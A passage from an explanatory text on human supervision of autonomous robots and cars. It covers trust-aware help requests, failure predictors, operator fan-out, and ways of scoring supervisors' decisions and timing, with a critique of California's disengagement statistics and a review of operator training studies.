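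The calculation leaves out the supervisor's decision to intervene. A person who doesn't trust the robot may override it even when it hasn't asked for help. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) includes this possibility in its model. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm on wheels collected objects from grocery shelves while a person watched. For each object, the robot either tried to collect it or asked the person to do so by remote control. If the robot tried, the person could interrupt and take over.

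The team scored 3 points when the robot succeeded, 1 when it asked for help and 0 when the person interrupted, and lost 4 when the robot failed. The robot succeeded in 97% of easy attempts and 75% of hard ones, where obstacles blocked the direct path. An uninterrupted hard attempt was therefore worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. But people interrupted about 18% of hard attempts, which reduced the average to 1.02, almost the same as the 1 point for asking for help.

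Mangalindan and colleagues used data from 33 people to estimate how trust affected these interruptions. They modelled trust as either high or low and inferred it from the person's actions and what had happened so far. In hard attempts, people with high trust let the robot continue 94% of the time and people with low trust only 43%. Such an attempt was therefore worth about 1.18 points when trust was high and 0.54 when it was low. The best policy was for the robot to attempt every easy object, and to attempt a hard one only if the probability of high trust was above 0.73.

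Trust also changed with the robot's results. A failure on an easy object turned high trust into low trust 71% of the time, compared with 33% for a failure on a hard one. Success on a hard object turned low trust into high trust 64% of the time, while success on an easy one never did. Asking for help with a hard object appeared to restore trust 13% of the time, but the standard error was 17 percentage points, so the data do not establish that asking for help restores trust.

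The 0.73 threshold hardly depends on these changes. At that probability, the supervisor would let the robot continue about 80% of the time, which makes an attempt worth 1 point, the same as asking. So a robot that considered only the current object would have followed almost the same rule.

In a second experiment, 18 people worked with both this robot and one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the robot that took account of trust and 69 with the other, a significant difference. Trust ratings were also higher, at 50.7 against 44.9. The size of the gain is doubtful, however. If the success rates were the same as before, a robot that attempted all 40 objects without interruption would average about 81 points, so the median of 84 probably includes some luck. The experiment also didn't include a robot that asked for help with every hard object, so it is unclear how much of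 the gain came from estimating trust and how much from asking at all.

### A failure predictor that over-warned

All of these rules need an estimate of p, and a robot can learn one from its own failures. Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, did this for a robot that steers a guidewire and catheter through the veins of the brain, a route doctors use to place electrodes without opening the skull. The robot learned to navigate entirely in simulation. They then used its successful and failed attempts to train a separate neural network to estimate the probability of failure within the next 20 control steps. The network gave a warning when its estimate reached 50%.

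In simulation, the predictor gave a warning before 99.3% to 100% of failures and a false alarm in 0.8% to 6.7% of successful attempts. These ranges cover two stretches of the route and two sets of veins, one of which the predictor had not trained on. The median warning came about three seconds before failure, roughly the average takeover time for drivers.

Even these figures show that a smaller share of warnings is correct when failures are rare. In the condition with the most false alarms, the robot failed in 145 of 250 attempts, and 144 of the 151 attempts with a warning (95%) ended in failure. In the condition with the fewest false alarms, the robot failed only four times. The predictor caught all four failures but also gave two false alarms, so only 67% of its warnings were correct.

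The team then tested the robot on 3D-printed models of the veins under X-ray imaging, and it reached the target in 14 of 20 runs. Estimated risk rose before the failures, but it was also high in successful runs. In those, it averaged more than 50% for much of the later part of the longer stretch and rose to between 40% and 60% on the shorter one. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that the guidewire's motion and timing, or the positions extracted from the images, differed from those in the simulation.

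The false-alarm rate for the physical runs was not reported. If every run had produced a warning, only 30% of the warnings would have been true. At that level, many of the students in the chemical plant ignored alarms they could not check. A surgeon watching an X-ray image can check a warning, but doing so takes attention away from a delicate procedure.

The robot could also respond to its own risk estimate by pulling the guidewire back when the predicted risk stayed above 80% for six steps. Robertshaw and colleagues ran no comparison without this response, so their results don't show whether it prevented failures or interrupted runs that would have succeeded. An automatic response avoids the cry-wolf effect, but each false alarm still triggers an unnecessary response. Before using such a predictor on a new machine, engineers would need to measure its false alarms there and adjust the warning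 level.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Requests from one robot compete with requests from others when a person supervises several. Two quantities give a first estimate of how many the person can handle. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working properly again. The number of robots one person can keep busy, called the fan-out, is

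fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can travel for 90 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 30 seconds. The fan-out is 90/30 + 1 = 4. While one robot travels, the operator can help the other three for 30 seconds each and then return to the first just as it needs help again.

This leaves no time for the operator to find out which robot needs help and what has happened to it. If switching takes ten seconds, each robot occupies the operator for 40 seconds of every 120, so the operator can handle only three.

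The formula also assumes that the robots need help at regular intervals. In practice, two may need help at the same time, and one has to wait while the operator helps the other. Queueing theory can estimate these delays. The table uses the same averages of 90 and 30 seconds but assumes that both times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. It ignores switching time.

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait for help |
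|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 8 s |
| 4 | 79% | 31 s |
| 6 | 95% | 70 s |
| 8 | 99% | 122 s |

With four robots, the formula predicts that robots never wait and the operator is always busy. If requests arrive at random, however, each robot waits about half a minute for help, and the operator is idle a fifth of the time. Adding two more robots to fill that idle time would more than double the wait.

Whether a wait matters depends on what the robot is doing. A delivery robot standing on a wide pavement loses half a minute, whereas a car approaching cones at motorway speed would reach them long before the operator was free. One person can therefore supervise several machines if they can stop safely and wait, as driverless taxis with remote assistance are meant to do, but not if they may need a takeover within seconds.

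### Choosing which machine to help

Interaction times also depend on how people divide their attention. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment in which 16 people supervised two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to collect objects from an unmapped building. The operator assigned destinations, corrected routes and helped each robot pick up its object. To help with a pickup, the operator had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for searching camera images. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

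Operators scored highest with four to six robots and lower with eight. An operator with eight robots could have left two outside, but only three people did something like this. Most sent too many robots into the building and then spent the last minute trying to get them out, often without an object.

Crandall and colleagues tried to improve these choices with a computer model that simulated how robots progressed with and without attention, how long the operator took to switch between them, and which one the operator chose. They then searched for the best order of priorities in each minute. The resulting order gave low priority to sending robots into the building during the last three minutes. The model predicted that following this order would raise the average score with eight robots by nearly three points.

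Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three ways. In manual mode, they chose which robot to help. In guided mode, the display highlighted the recommended robots, but people could choose any of them. In automatic mode, they pressed a "Next" button and the computer chose.

Average scores were slightly lower in automatic mode, but the differences were not significant. People took 1.6 seconds longer to help each robot in automatic mode than in manual mode, apparently because they had to work out what was happening with a robot they had not chosen. Eight of the twelve people preferred guided mode, and eight liked automatic mode least, although it reduced their reported workload. People followed the recommendations about 60% of the time in guided mode. In manual mode, where the recommendations were hidden, their choices matched them 50% of the time.

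A small equipment change also made the model's predictions inaccurate. After a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive, the average map search took 15 seconds instead of 20, and Crandall and colleagues had to correct the model before they could test it. They concluded that such models should guide operators' attention but not dictate it.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the scores alone do not support it. Twelve people are too few to show that the modes were equally good. The analysis also treated the 36 missions as if 36 different people had flown them, which wastes the main advantage of having each person try every mode. The longer interaction time and the model's sensitivity to small changes are stronger evidence for the conclusion.

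A computer could instead learn priorities from the operator. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) recorded which robot a person chose to control when there were only a few to watch. They used these choices to estimate how useful it would be for the person to control a robot in a given situation. In a larger fleet, their system then automatically gave the person the robot with the highest estimate.

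The method treats each choice as a comparison. If an operator helps robot A while robot B is also stuck, this shows only that A seemed more urgent. A simpler method would wrongly label B as "not needing help". In tests with a simulated operator, where the right choice was known, the comparison method learned from fleets of four robots and then picked the right robot out of twelve 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler method.

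Twelve people then supervised twelve robots in a video-game environment, and they did significantly better with this help than without it. Fleet size or the task may explain the contrast with Crandall's automatic mode, since the robots in the game did not have to share one building or leave it by a deadline. The method copies the operator's priorities, so it would reproduce a habit such as sending too many robots into a building.

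The best way to reduce competition for a supervisor's attention may be to build robots that seldom need it. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush et al., 2023) describes how a University of Colorado team did this for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a search-and-rescue contest in tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. One supervisor at the entrance oversaw two wheeled robots and two four-legged ones as they looked for objects such as backpacks and phones. Radio contact was unreliable underground, so each robot had to be able to continue alone.

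When a robot was in communication with the supervisor, the supervisor could see its position, goal and planned path, and could send it to a particular place or drive it with a joystick. The supervisor made five such interventions in the 60-minute final run, and the team came third.

Five interventions among four robots is one for every 48 minutes of robot operation. If each had taken a minute, the formula would give a fan-out of almost 50, which is too high because the supervisor also had to review the robots' reports of objects before submitting them. That took attention but didn't count as an intervention. The robots may also have needed help more than five times, since a robot out of radio range could need help and not receive it.

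## Measuring how well a supervisor decides

Judging a supervisor's decisions requires finding out which ones were wrong and deciding how serious each kind of error is. A count of interventions, such as the five by the University of Colorado's supervisor, can't measure how good the decisions were.

### Two supervisors, one machine

Suppose two supervisors, A and B, each watch the same machine in the same 1,000 simulated episodes, such as approaches to a lane closure. The machine would fail in 20 of them if no one intervened.

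| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 18 | 14 |
| Failures missed | 2 | 6 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 98 | 10 |
| Machine correctly left alone | 882 | 970 |
| Accuracy (share of decisions that were right) | 90.0% | 98.4% |

The empirical expected loss is the average loss per episode that a supervisor's decisions actually produced. To calculate it, we multiply the number of errors of each kind by the extra loss each one causes compared with the right decision in the same episode, add the results and divide by the number of episodes. An unnecessary intervention adds c, and a missed failure adds L(1 − h) − c, because catching the failure would also have produced some loss.

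If the penalty is 100 for a missed failure and 1 for an unnecessary intervention, A's penalties total 2 × 100 + 98 × 1 = 298, and B's total 6 × 100 + 10 × 1 = 610. The averages are 0.298 and 0.610 per episode, so A is the better supervisor. If the penalty for an unnecessary intervention rises to 10, the totals are 1,180 for A and 700 for B, so B is better. A misses four fewer failures than B but makes 88 more unnecessary interventions, so B is better whenever the penalty for an unnecessary intervention exceeds 400/88, or about 4.5.

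Accuracy favours B whatever the costs are, because it gives both kinds of error the same weight. It would also favour a supervisor who never intervened in any of the 1,000 episodes, who would be right 98.0% of the time and lose 2,000. An evaluator who doesn't know the costs can still report the break-even point. A is better if an unnecessary intervention costs less than about 4.5% of what a missed failure costs.

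Twenty failures are also too few to rank people reliably. The difference between 18 and 14 catches could easily be chance, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.24. To estimate a catch rate of around 80% to within five percentage points, an evaluator needs about 250 failures, which means 12,500 episodes at this failure rate.

### Regret and the best available rule

A supervisor who works at night will probably incur a larger loss than an equally good one who works by day. Regret accounts for this by subtracting the loss of the best available rule from the supervisor's loss. The rule must use only what the supervisor could have known at the time. A rule with perfect hindsight would make no errors, so even a faultless supervisor would show a large regret whenever the evidence was poor.

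Signal detection theory gives one estimate of the best rule available to each supervisor. A's rates of hits and false alarms imply a sensitivity (d′) of 2.56, and B's imply 2.84. If the evidence follows two normal distributions with equal spread, we can calculate what each supervisor would have lost with their own sensitivity and the criterion that minimizes expected loss.

| | Unnecessary intervention costs 1 | Unnecessary intervention costs 10 |
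|---|---|---|
| A, actual loss | 298 | 1,180 |
| A, with the best criterion | 274 | 789 |
| B, actual loss | 610 | 700 |
| B, with the best criterion | 213 | 622 |

When the penalty for an unnecessary intervention is 1, A's regret is 24 and B's is 397. B demands far too much evidence before intervening and should accept about 118 unnecessary interventions to catch 95% of failures. When the penalty is 10, B's criterion is nearly right and A intervenes much too often.

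With the best criterion, B would do better than A at either cost. But the difference in d′ is 0.28 with a standard error of about 0.5, so these episodes don't show that B is better at recognising failures. The difference in criterion is much clearer, because the difference between 98 and 10 unnecessary interventions in 980 normal episodes is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Reliance on the machine's judgement

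Researchers who study how people use AI advice face a similar problem and have often graded reliance by its outcome. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) summarises the traditional definition, under which a person over-relies by accepting a wrong recommendation and under-relies by rejecting a right one. By that standard, a driver who leaves the car in control when p is 0.001 has over-relied if the car then fails, even though the decision was correct on the evidence.

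Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, proposed a definition of reliance that doesn't depend on luck. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the machine's output when their own judgement differs from it. For a supervisor, the output is the action the machine is about to take, and the reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the supervisor leaves the machine in control.

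The method compares the person's actual score with three others. The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the machine or always following one's own judgement. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best choice in each case. The constrained benchmark is the score of the same ideal decision-maker when forced to follow the machine exactly as often as the real person did. From these come two losses:

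reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In an invented example, a driver disagrees with the car on 100 occasions and gets one point for each correct decision. In 60 of the disagreements, the road is clear and the car is right 90% of the time. In the other 40, the lane markings are confusing and the car is right 40% of the time. A driver who always follows the car scores 54 + 16 = 70, which is the baseline. An ideal driver would follow the car on clear roads and override it where the markings are confusing, scoring 54 + 24 = 78.

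The real driver leaves the car in control in 80 of the 100 disagreements. An ideal driver restricted to 20 overrides would use them all where the markings are confusing and score 74. The real driver uses 17 there and wastes three on clear roads, scoring 71. The reliance loss is (78 − 74)/8 = 0.5, and the discrimination loss is (74 − 71)/8 = 0.375. Overriding more often would help this driver, and so would learning which situations confuse the car.

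But this split can mislead. A driver who can't tell the two situations apart does best by always leaving the car in control, which scores 70. The constrained benchmark is then also 70, so the formulas give a reliance loss of 1 and a discrimination loss of 0. A reader could conclude from these numbers that the driver relies on the car too much, when the driver's whole problem is discrimination. If the driver responded by overriding at random, the score would fall. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that efforts to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

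Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it more than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

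In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the people's opinions. To measure how well people supervise, an experiment needs tasks in which a person can sometimes improve on the machine.

The framework is difficult to apply to driving because it needs the driver's own judgement, formed without the machine's. Researchers could freeze a simulator and ask what the driver would do next, but asking may change the result. In the third experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who committed to a judgement before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. The framework also allows only a choice between two recommendations, whereas a driver has other options, such as easing off the accelerator. The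 ideal decision-maker's score is also hard to estimate because no two road scenes are identical. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that the observed cases were fully representative, which overstates how well the ideal decision-maker could do in practice, though a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

### Gains as drivers perceive them

All of these scores need costs, and one way to obtain them is to ask drivers. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* takes this approach to situations in which a car suggests an action and the driver decides. In a first study, 315 people in China rated the gain or loss from each combination of suggestion and decision on a scale from −10 to 10. They assumed that the suggestion was correct. These are the average ratings for a possible collision at a junction:

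| | Car correctly suggests avoiding | Car correctly suggests not avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver avoids** | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| **Driver does not avoid** | −3.96 | 2.77 |

Real suggestions are sometimes wrong. Let a be the system's accuracy, G the rated gain from a decision if the suggestion is right, and G′ the rated gain from the same decision if the opposite suggestion would have been right. Then

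Actual Achieved Gain = sum over the driver's decisions of aG + (1 − a)G′

Optimal Perceived Gain = the largest value this sum could have had

Suppose a car with 90% accuracy suggests not avoiding. A driver who follows the suggestion has an expected gain of 0.9 × 2.77 − 0.1 × 3.96 = 2.10, and one who avoids anyway has an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 = 0.78. Following is optimal, so the driver who avoids has a shortfall of 1.32. This shortfall, the optimal gain minus the actual gain, is a form of regret measured in perceived gain.

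In the second study, 54 people decided without a time limit while the system's stated accuracy was 60%, 90% or 99%. Their average gain was 15.4% below the optimum. In the third study, another 54 people had a time limit, and the system's stated accuracy was 90%. Their average gain was 24.4% below the optimum with 2.5 seconds to decide, 38.4% below with 1.5 seconds and 48.8% below with half a second.

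The results support the claim that people came closer to the optimum when they had more time, but not the researchers' stronger claim that the two gains converge when drivers have more than 3.5 seconds. That figure is the average time people took in the second study, and no experiment compared limits above and below it. Participants answered by pressing keys, so the times leave out most of a physical takeover.

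A fourth study used the scores to try to improve decisions. Eight people heard beeps either only in the situations where earlier participants had done badly, in every situation, or never. They achieved 79.0% of the optimal gain with selective beeps, 40.5% with beeps in every situation and 29.0% with none. These figures are probably very noisy. People in the third study achieved about 51% with only half a second to decide, so it is odd that a group with a mixture of time limits managed only 29% without beeps.

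The main objection is that perceived gains aren't the same as real losses. In the ratings for the junction, failing to avoid a real collision is 9.53 points worse than avoiding it, while avoiding for no reason is 2.52 points worse than carrying on. Failing to avoid a collision is therefore rated less than four times as bad as a short delay. With those ratings, a driver should obey a suggestion not to avoid if the system is more than 79% accurate. With the losses used for the cones, L = 1000 and c = 20, failing to avoid a collision is nearly 50 times as bad, and the system has to be about 98% accurate before the driver should obey. A driver who avoids despite contrary advice from a 90% accurate system therefore looks irrational under the junction ratings but sensible under the cone losses.

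The ratings for overtaking are stranger still. The researchers had told participants that overtaking against correct advice might cause an accident, yet it got an average rating of +0.55, while failing to overtake when it was safe got −2.74. Unless the published table has these two entries swapped, a missed chance to overtake scores worse than a dangerous manoeuvre.

The second and third studies also used the first group's average ratings to score other people, so someone who cared more about safety than average would appear to make poor decisions. And the percentages depend on where zero lies on the rating scale. If every rating were five points higher, the shortfall in points would stay the same, but the percentage would shrink. The ratings are still useful evidence of what drivers want from a car, which can help explain why they override it.

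### Scoring the moment of intervention

A supervisor can correctly decide to intervene and still do so too late. The simplest timing score is the delay between the start of the failure and the intervention. Another score is the margin left when the supervisor intervenes, such as the time to lane crossing in the Leeds steering experiment. For an obstacle, the usual margin is the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the car's closing speed. A driver who brakes 92 metres before the cones at 110 km/h has a time to collision of about three seconds.

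These scores can conflict, since a quick response to a sharp swerve may leave less room than a slow response to a gentle drift. Liang and colleagues classify scenarios as high urgency if a collision is at most eight seconds away, medium if it is eight to 15 seconds away, and low otherwise. Comparing drivers within a class avoids rewarding people for getting easier failures.

Neither score measures loss, though. A delay matters only if it raises h, the chance that the intervention fails. Suppose a failure has a loss of L = 1000. A delay that cuts the margin from four seconds to three and raises h from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 40 to the expected loss. A delay that cuts the margin from three seconds to one and raises h from 0.05 to 0.4 adds 350. Two drivers with the same average margin can therefore have very different expected losses, and the one with a few very small margins usually has the higher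 expected loss.

Measuring a delay also requires a starting point, and a failure may not have a precise one. If the car never responds to the cones, the failure could have begun when its cameras should first have detected them, 300 metres away, or at the last point where moderate braking would have stopped the car, about 117 metres away. The car takes six seconds to travel between those points, longer than most reaction times anyone would want to measure.

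*FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by marking the onset of each failure as an interval. The data set contains 629 failures by a simulated robot arm that acts on camera images and written instructions. For each, an annotator marked the earliest frame at which the failure might have begun and a frame by which it had certainly happened. The target length for these intervals was 10 to 40 frames, or half a second to two seconds if each frame is one step of the robot's control loop.

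An evaluator could score supervisors against such an interval. Suppose a failure began somewhere between 10.0 and 11.5 seconds into a recording. A supervisor who intervened at 13.0 seconds had a delay of between 1.5 and 3.0 seconds. One who intervened at 10.8 seconds may have reacted quickly or acted before anything had gone wrong, and the evaluator can't tell which from the recording. But a third supervisor who intervened at 13.6 seconds in the same recording was 0.6 seconds slower than the first, whenever the failure began. Showing everyone the same failures therefore removes much of the uncertainty from comparisons between people.

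Li and colleagues used the intervals to collect human takeovers for training the robot, not to score anyone's timing. The computer randomly picked the frame within the interval at which each takeover began. One person marked all the intervals, so it is unknown how closely two annotators would agree.

### Why disengagements per mile is a poor measure

The best-known public statistic about supervisors of automated cars comes from California. Since 2014, the state has required companies with testing permits to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The most recent figures cover more than nine million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. Dividing these "disengagements" by the distance driven gives a rate that seems to measure the car's reliability.

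The disengagement rate depends on the supervisor as well as the car, as A's and B's records show. If each episode is one mile, A has 116 disengagements in 1,000 miles and B has 24. If one company employed A and another employed B, the first company's car would look almost five times worse, although the cars are identical. B's six missed failures don't count as disengagements. A company could improve its rate by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would make its tests more dangerous.

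The rate also depends on where the cars drive, since supervisors have fewer reasons to intervene per mile on an empty motorway than in a city centre. It excludes miles driven under a deployment permit. The California DMV's announcement of the latest figures, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

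California abandoned the measure in new rules adopted in April 2026. Some provisions took effect at once and others are being phased in, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The old requirement covered every deactivation of the automated mode, including routine and precautionary ones. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department removed it because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

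In its place, companies must report certain system failures, meaning malfunctions or degradations that prevent the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A test driver's takeover counts only if it was a response to such a failure. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists immobilised vehicles and collisions among the other reportable events, depending on the permit. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

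Companies must also report hard braking, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The version the department proposed in February defined this as slowing by at least three metres per second, with a deceleration above five metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. A recording device can detect this without anyone judging whether the braking was needed. But hard braking can be the right response to a child in the road, so a low count isn't always good.

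The new definition of a reportable takeover is better because it no longer penalises cautious safety drivers. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide whether a takeover was a response to a system failure or just a precaution. If the driver steers around the cones while every component of the car appears to be working, the company may record the takeover as a precaution, even though the car had not detected the closed lane. Silent failures like this are the hardest to classify and may be the most likely to be left out of the figures.

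### What the machine would have done

Every measure in this section except the timing scores and hard braking depends on knowing what would have happened without the intervention. In the example of A and B, we knew this from the simulator. On a road, A's employer would know only that there were 116 overrides and two accidents. Depending on how many overrides were necessary, A could have caught anywhere from none of two failures to 116 of 118. B's employer would see 24 overrides and six accidents, so the machine would have failed between six and 30 times.

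B's record is more informative about the machine because B left it alone more often. But episodes without intervention are a biased sample, since they are the ones that looked safe to the supervisor. The machine failed in two of the 884 episodes that A left alone, or 0.2%, when its true failure rate was 2%. A company that judged its software only by driving without intervention would underestimate its failure rate by a factor of almost nine.

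Leaving the machine in control at randomly chosen moments of doubt would remove this bias. This could be acceptable for a delivery robot on an empty pavement, where a failure would only cause a delay of a few minutes, but it would be unacceptable for a car heading towards roadworks with people in them.

The alternative is to return to the same moment in a simulation, as the experiments with software agents in ALFWorld did. *FailPoint-X* makes this possible for a robot arm. Li and colleagues saved the simulator's complete state, including the layout of the scene, and reconstructed the state of the gripper's controller from its preceding actions. They verified that each restart from the 384 failures reserved for testing began in exactly the recorded physical state, so any controller can continue from the same point.

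If the controller's choices include some randomness, one restart isn't enough. Suppose an evaluator restarts the machine 20 times from the moment of an override, and it fails 15 times. The best estimate of p at that moment is 0.75, which the evaluator can compare with the threshold for intervening. The supervisor then gets credit for a sound decision even if the machine would have happened to succeed that time.

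Restarts with a person in control can give an estimate of h in the same way. In *FailPoint-X*, the human operator completed the robot's task in 88.8% of attempts, which implies an h of about 0.11. This is only a rough guide to a real takeover, because the operator had up to 90 seconds for each attempt, tried again from the same frame after failing, and never had to notice the problem first.

Even with perfect restarts, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure. Li and colleagues initially counted a run as failed if the robot took more than one and a half times the average length of a human demonstration, then excluded near-misses. A robot that was slowly recovering could therefore count as failed, and overriding it then would look necessary even though it only saved time.

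Restarts are much less exact for a car on a public road. Engineers can rebuild the scene from the car's sensor recordings, but other people would have reacted differently if the driver had not taken over. A lorry driver who braked when the car swerved might otherwise have kept going. Engineers have to model those reactions, so the estimate of p will usually be a range. If the threshold is 0.02, a range of 0.3 to 0.6 is enough to justify an override, but 0.005 to 0.05 leaves the question open.

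## Training operators to recognise failure

A supervisor who scores badly may not know what the machine can't do, may not notice that it is failing, or may notice and then mishandle the takeover. Each weakness needs a different kind of training, so a course that corrects one may not correct the others.

### What training can change

Learning a machine's limits changes how likely a supervisor thinks a failure is before she sees any sign of one. A driver might believe that her car fails to detect the cones at one closure in a thousand, then learn that the rate is one in a hundred. If the car doesn't slow for a closure, she should now take over, although the same sight would not quite have justified a takeover at the lower rate.

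Recognising the cues that precede a failure depends on sensitivity, or d′. An instructor might teach the driver that her car normally begins to slow at the first roadworks sign, so that she checks the speedometer there instead of waiting for the cones.

Better recovery skills lower h, the chance that an intervention fails, and so lower the threshold for intervening. A driver who has become better at emergency lane changes should therefore intervene on weaker evidence than before.

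Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, surveyed influential research on keeping supervisors attentive and found that about half of the studies proposed some form of conditioning, training or selection. The experiments that test these proposals are fewer and smaller.

### Teaching drivers what the car can't do

Most drivers get their instruction from the owner's manual, which they may not read. *Should I take over?* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such information helps drivers decide when to take over. In a driving simulator, 28 people watched projected videos of a partially automated car driving through a city. One group had received specific information about the car's functions and limitations, and the other had received none. Participants pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever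 they thought the car could no longer cope and they would take over on a real road. The researchers had already used the same system description to classify each video as requiring a takeover or not.

The information did not appear to help people decide correctly. Boelhouwer and colleagues concluded that it had not changed participants' mental models (their understanding of how the system behaves) enough. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If the two groups were the same size, the difference between them would have had to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That would be a very large effect for a short text.

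A later experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023) studied the decision to switch automation on, which requires much of the same knowledge as the decision to override it. Of their 45 drivers, 15 had no training, 15 read a nine-page manual, and 15 took a video course. Drivers on the course watched 20 clips of road scenes, judged whether the automation would be reliable in each, and received an explanation of the correct answer. The course also taught an acronym for the steps involved: recognise, understand, decide, prepare and act.

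Every driver then drove five motorway scenarios in a simulator. Thirty seconds into each, the car announced that its automation was available, and the driver had two minutes to decide whether to use it. The table shows how many of the 15 drivers in each group switched it on.

| Scenario | Right to switch on? | No training | Manual | Video course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road in the countryside | Yes | 13 | 11 | 13 |
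| Busier road in a built-up area | Yes | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Potholes | No | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Debris in the lane | No | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Glare | No | 12 | 1 | 2 |

Untrained drivers switched the automation on in 29 of 45 unsafe drives, compared with 14 for drivers who had read the manual and 15 for those who had taken the course. Both differences were significant. The course was no better than the manual at preventing this, but drivers who had taken it found the decisions less mentally demanding.

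Most of the improvement came from the glare scenario, in which a torch shone at the windscreen. Several untrained drivers reasoned that if they could see the road, the car could too. One sentence of instruction corrects that mistake, and almost everyone who received it decided correctly. In the other scenarios, either kind of training reduced unsafe activations only from 17 of 30 to 13 of 30.

Drivers who have been taught the limits of automation can still fail to act on them. The course had taught its drivers that a damaged road surface made the automation unreliable, yet in the pothole scenario ten of them switched it on, and none of the ten mentioned the surface when explaining why. They may not have seen the potholes, or may have seen them without connecting them to the lesson, but Merriman and colleagues had no eye-tracking data to determine which. In the debris scenario, most of the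 drivers who made a mistake had noticed the first obstacle but switched the automation on after passing it, without allowing for a second.

This difference between knowing a limit and spotting it in time may also explain why Boelhouwer's participants did not benefit. Merriman's drivers had two minutes to compare a fairly constant scene with a list of named conditions. In a city, a situation the car can't handle may last only a few seconds, and the driver has to recall the relevant limit while the scene changes.

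One response is to teach drivers while they are driving, at the moment the instruction applies. *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* compared a tutor built into a simulated car with a brochure that drivers read beforehand. During the first of three sessions, when the tutor was active, drivers who had it used the automation more appropriately and took over better than those given the brochure. In all three sessions, they relied on the car less often when they shouldn't have, but by the last session some of them trusted it too little.

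### Letting trainees experience failures

Telling operators that a machine can fail seems to affect them less than letting them see it fail. Much of the evidence comes from simulated process control, in which an automated aid raises an alarm when something goes wrong and then diagnoses the fault. Operators can make an omission error, by failing to act because the aid gave no alarm, or a commission error, by following incorrect advice from the aid.

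In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulation of this kind. During training, some saw the aid miss faults, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had seen misses were less complacent about the alarm and made fewer omission errors. But they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses, and followed wrong ones just as often.

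The participants seem to have learned about one kind of failure, in which the alarm stays silent during a fault. Someone who has seen this happen has a reason to check the gauges when there is no alarm. But when the alarm does sound, it has done what this person doubted it would do, so they have little reason to question the diagnosis that follows. An earlier experiment from the same Berlin laboratory also exposed trainees to rare failures of the aid. They checked its output more thoroughly afterwards, but still not as thoroughly as they should have.

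Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of automation failures in training*, compared the two kinds of failure directly by training 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process. One group's automation found and repaired every fault. Another's detected faults but sometimes misdiagnosed them, and the third's sometimes missed them altogether. A week later, they tested everyone for three hours with automation that failed in both ways.

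People made far more errors when the automation misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. Those who had trained with missed faults were especially likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, so their training may have prepared them for missed faults but left them less prepared for misdiagnoses. The groups finished training with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test, apparently because three hours with the new system affected their trust more than their experience with the old one.

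A driver could have the same gap in her training. If an instructor shows her that the car sometimes fails to detect cones, she may watch more closely when the display is empty but still trust it when it wrongly shows the next lane as clear. A course would need to cover both failures, and probably others that designers haven't yet seen.

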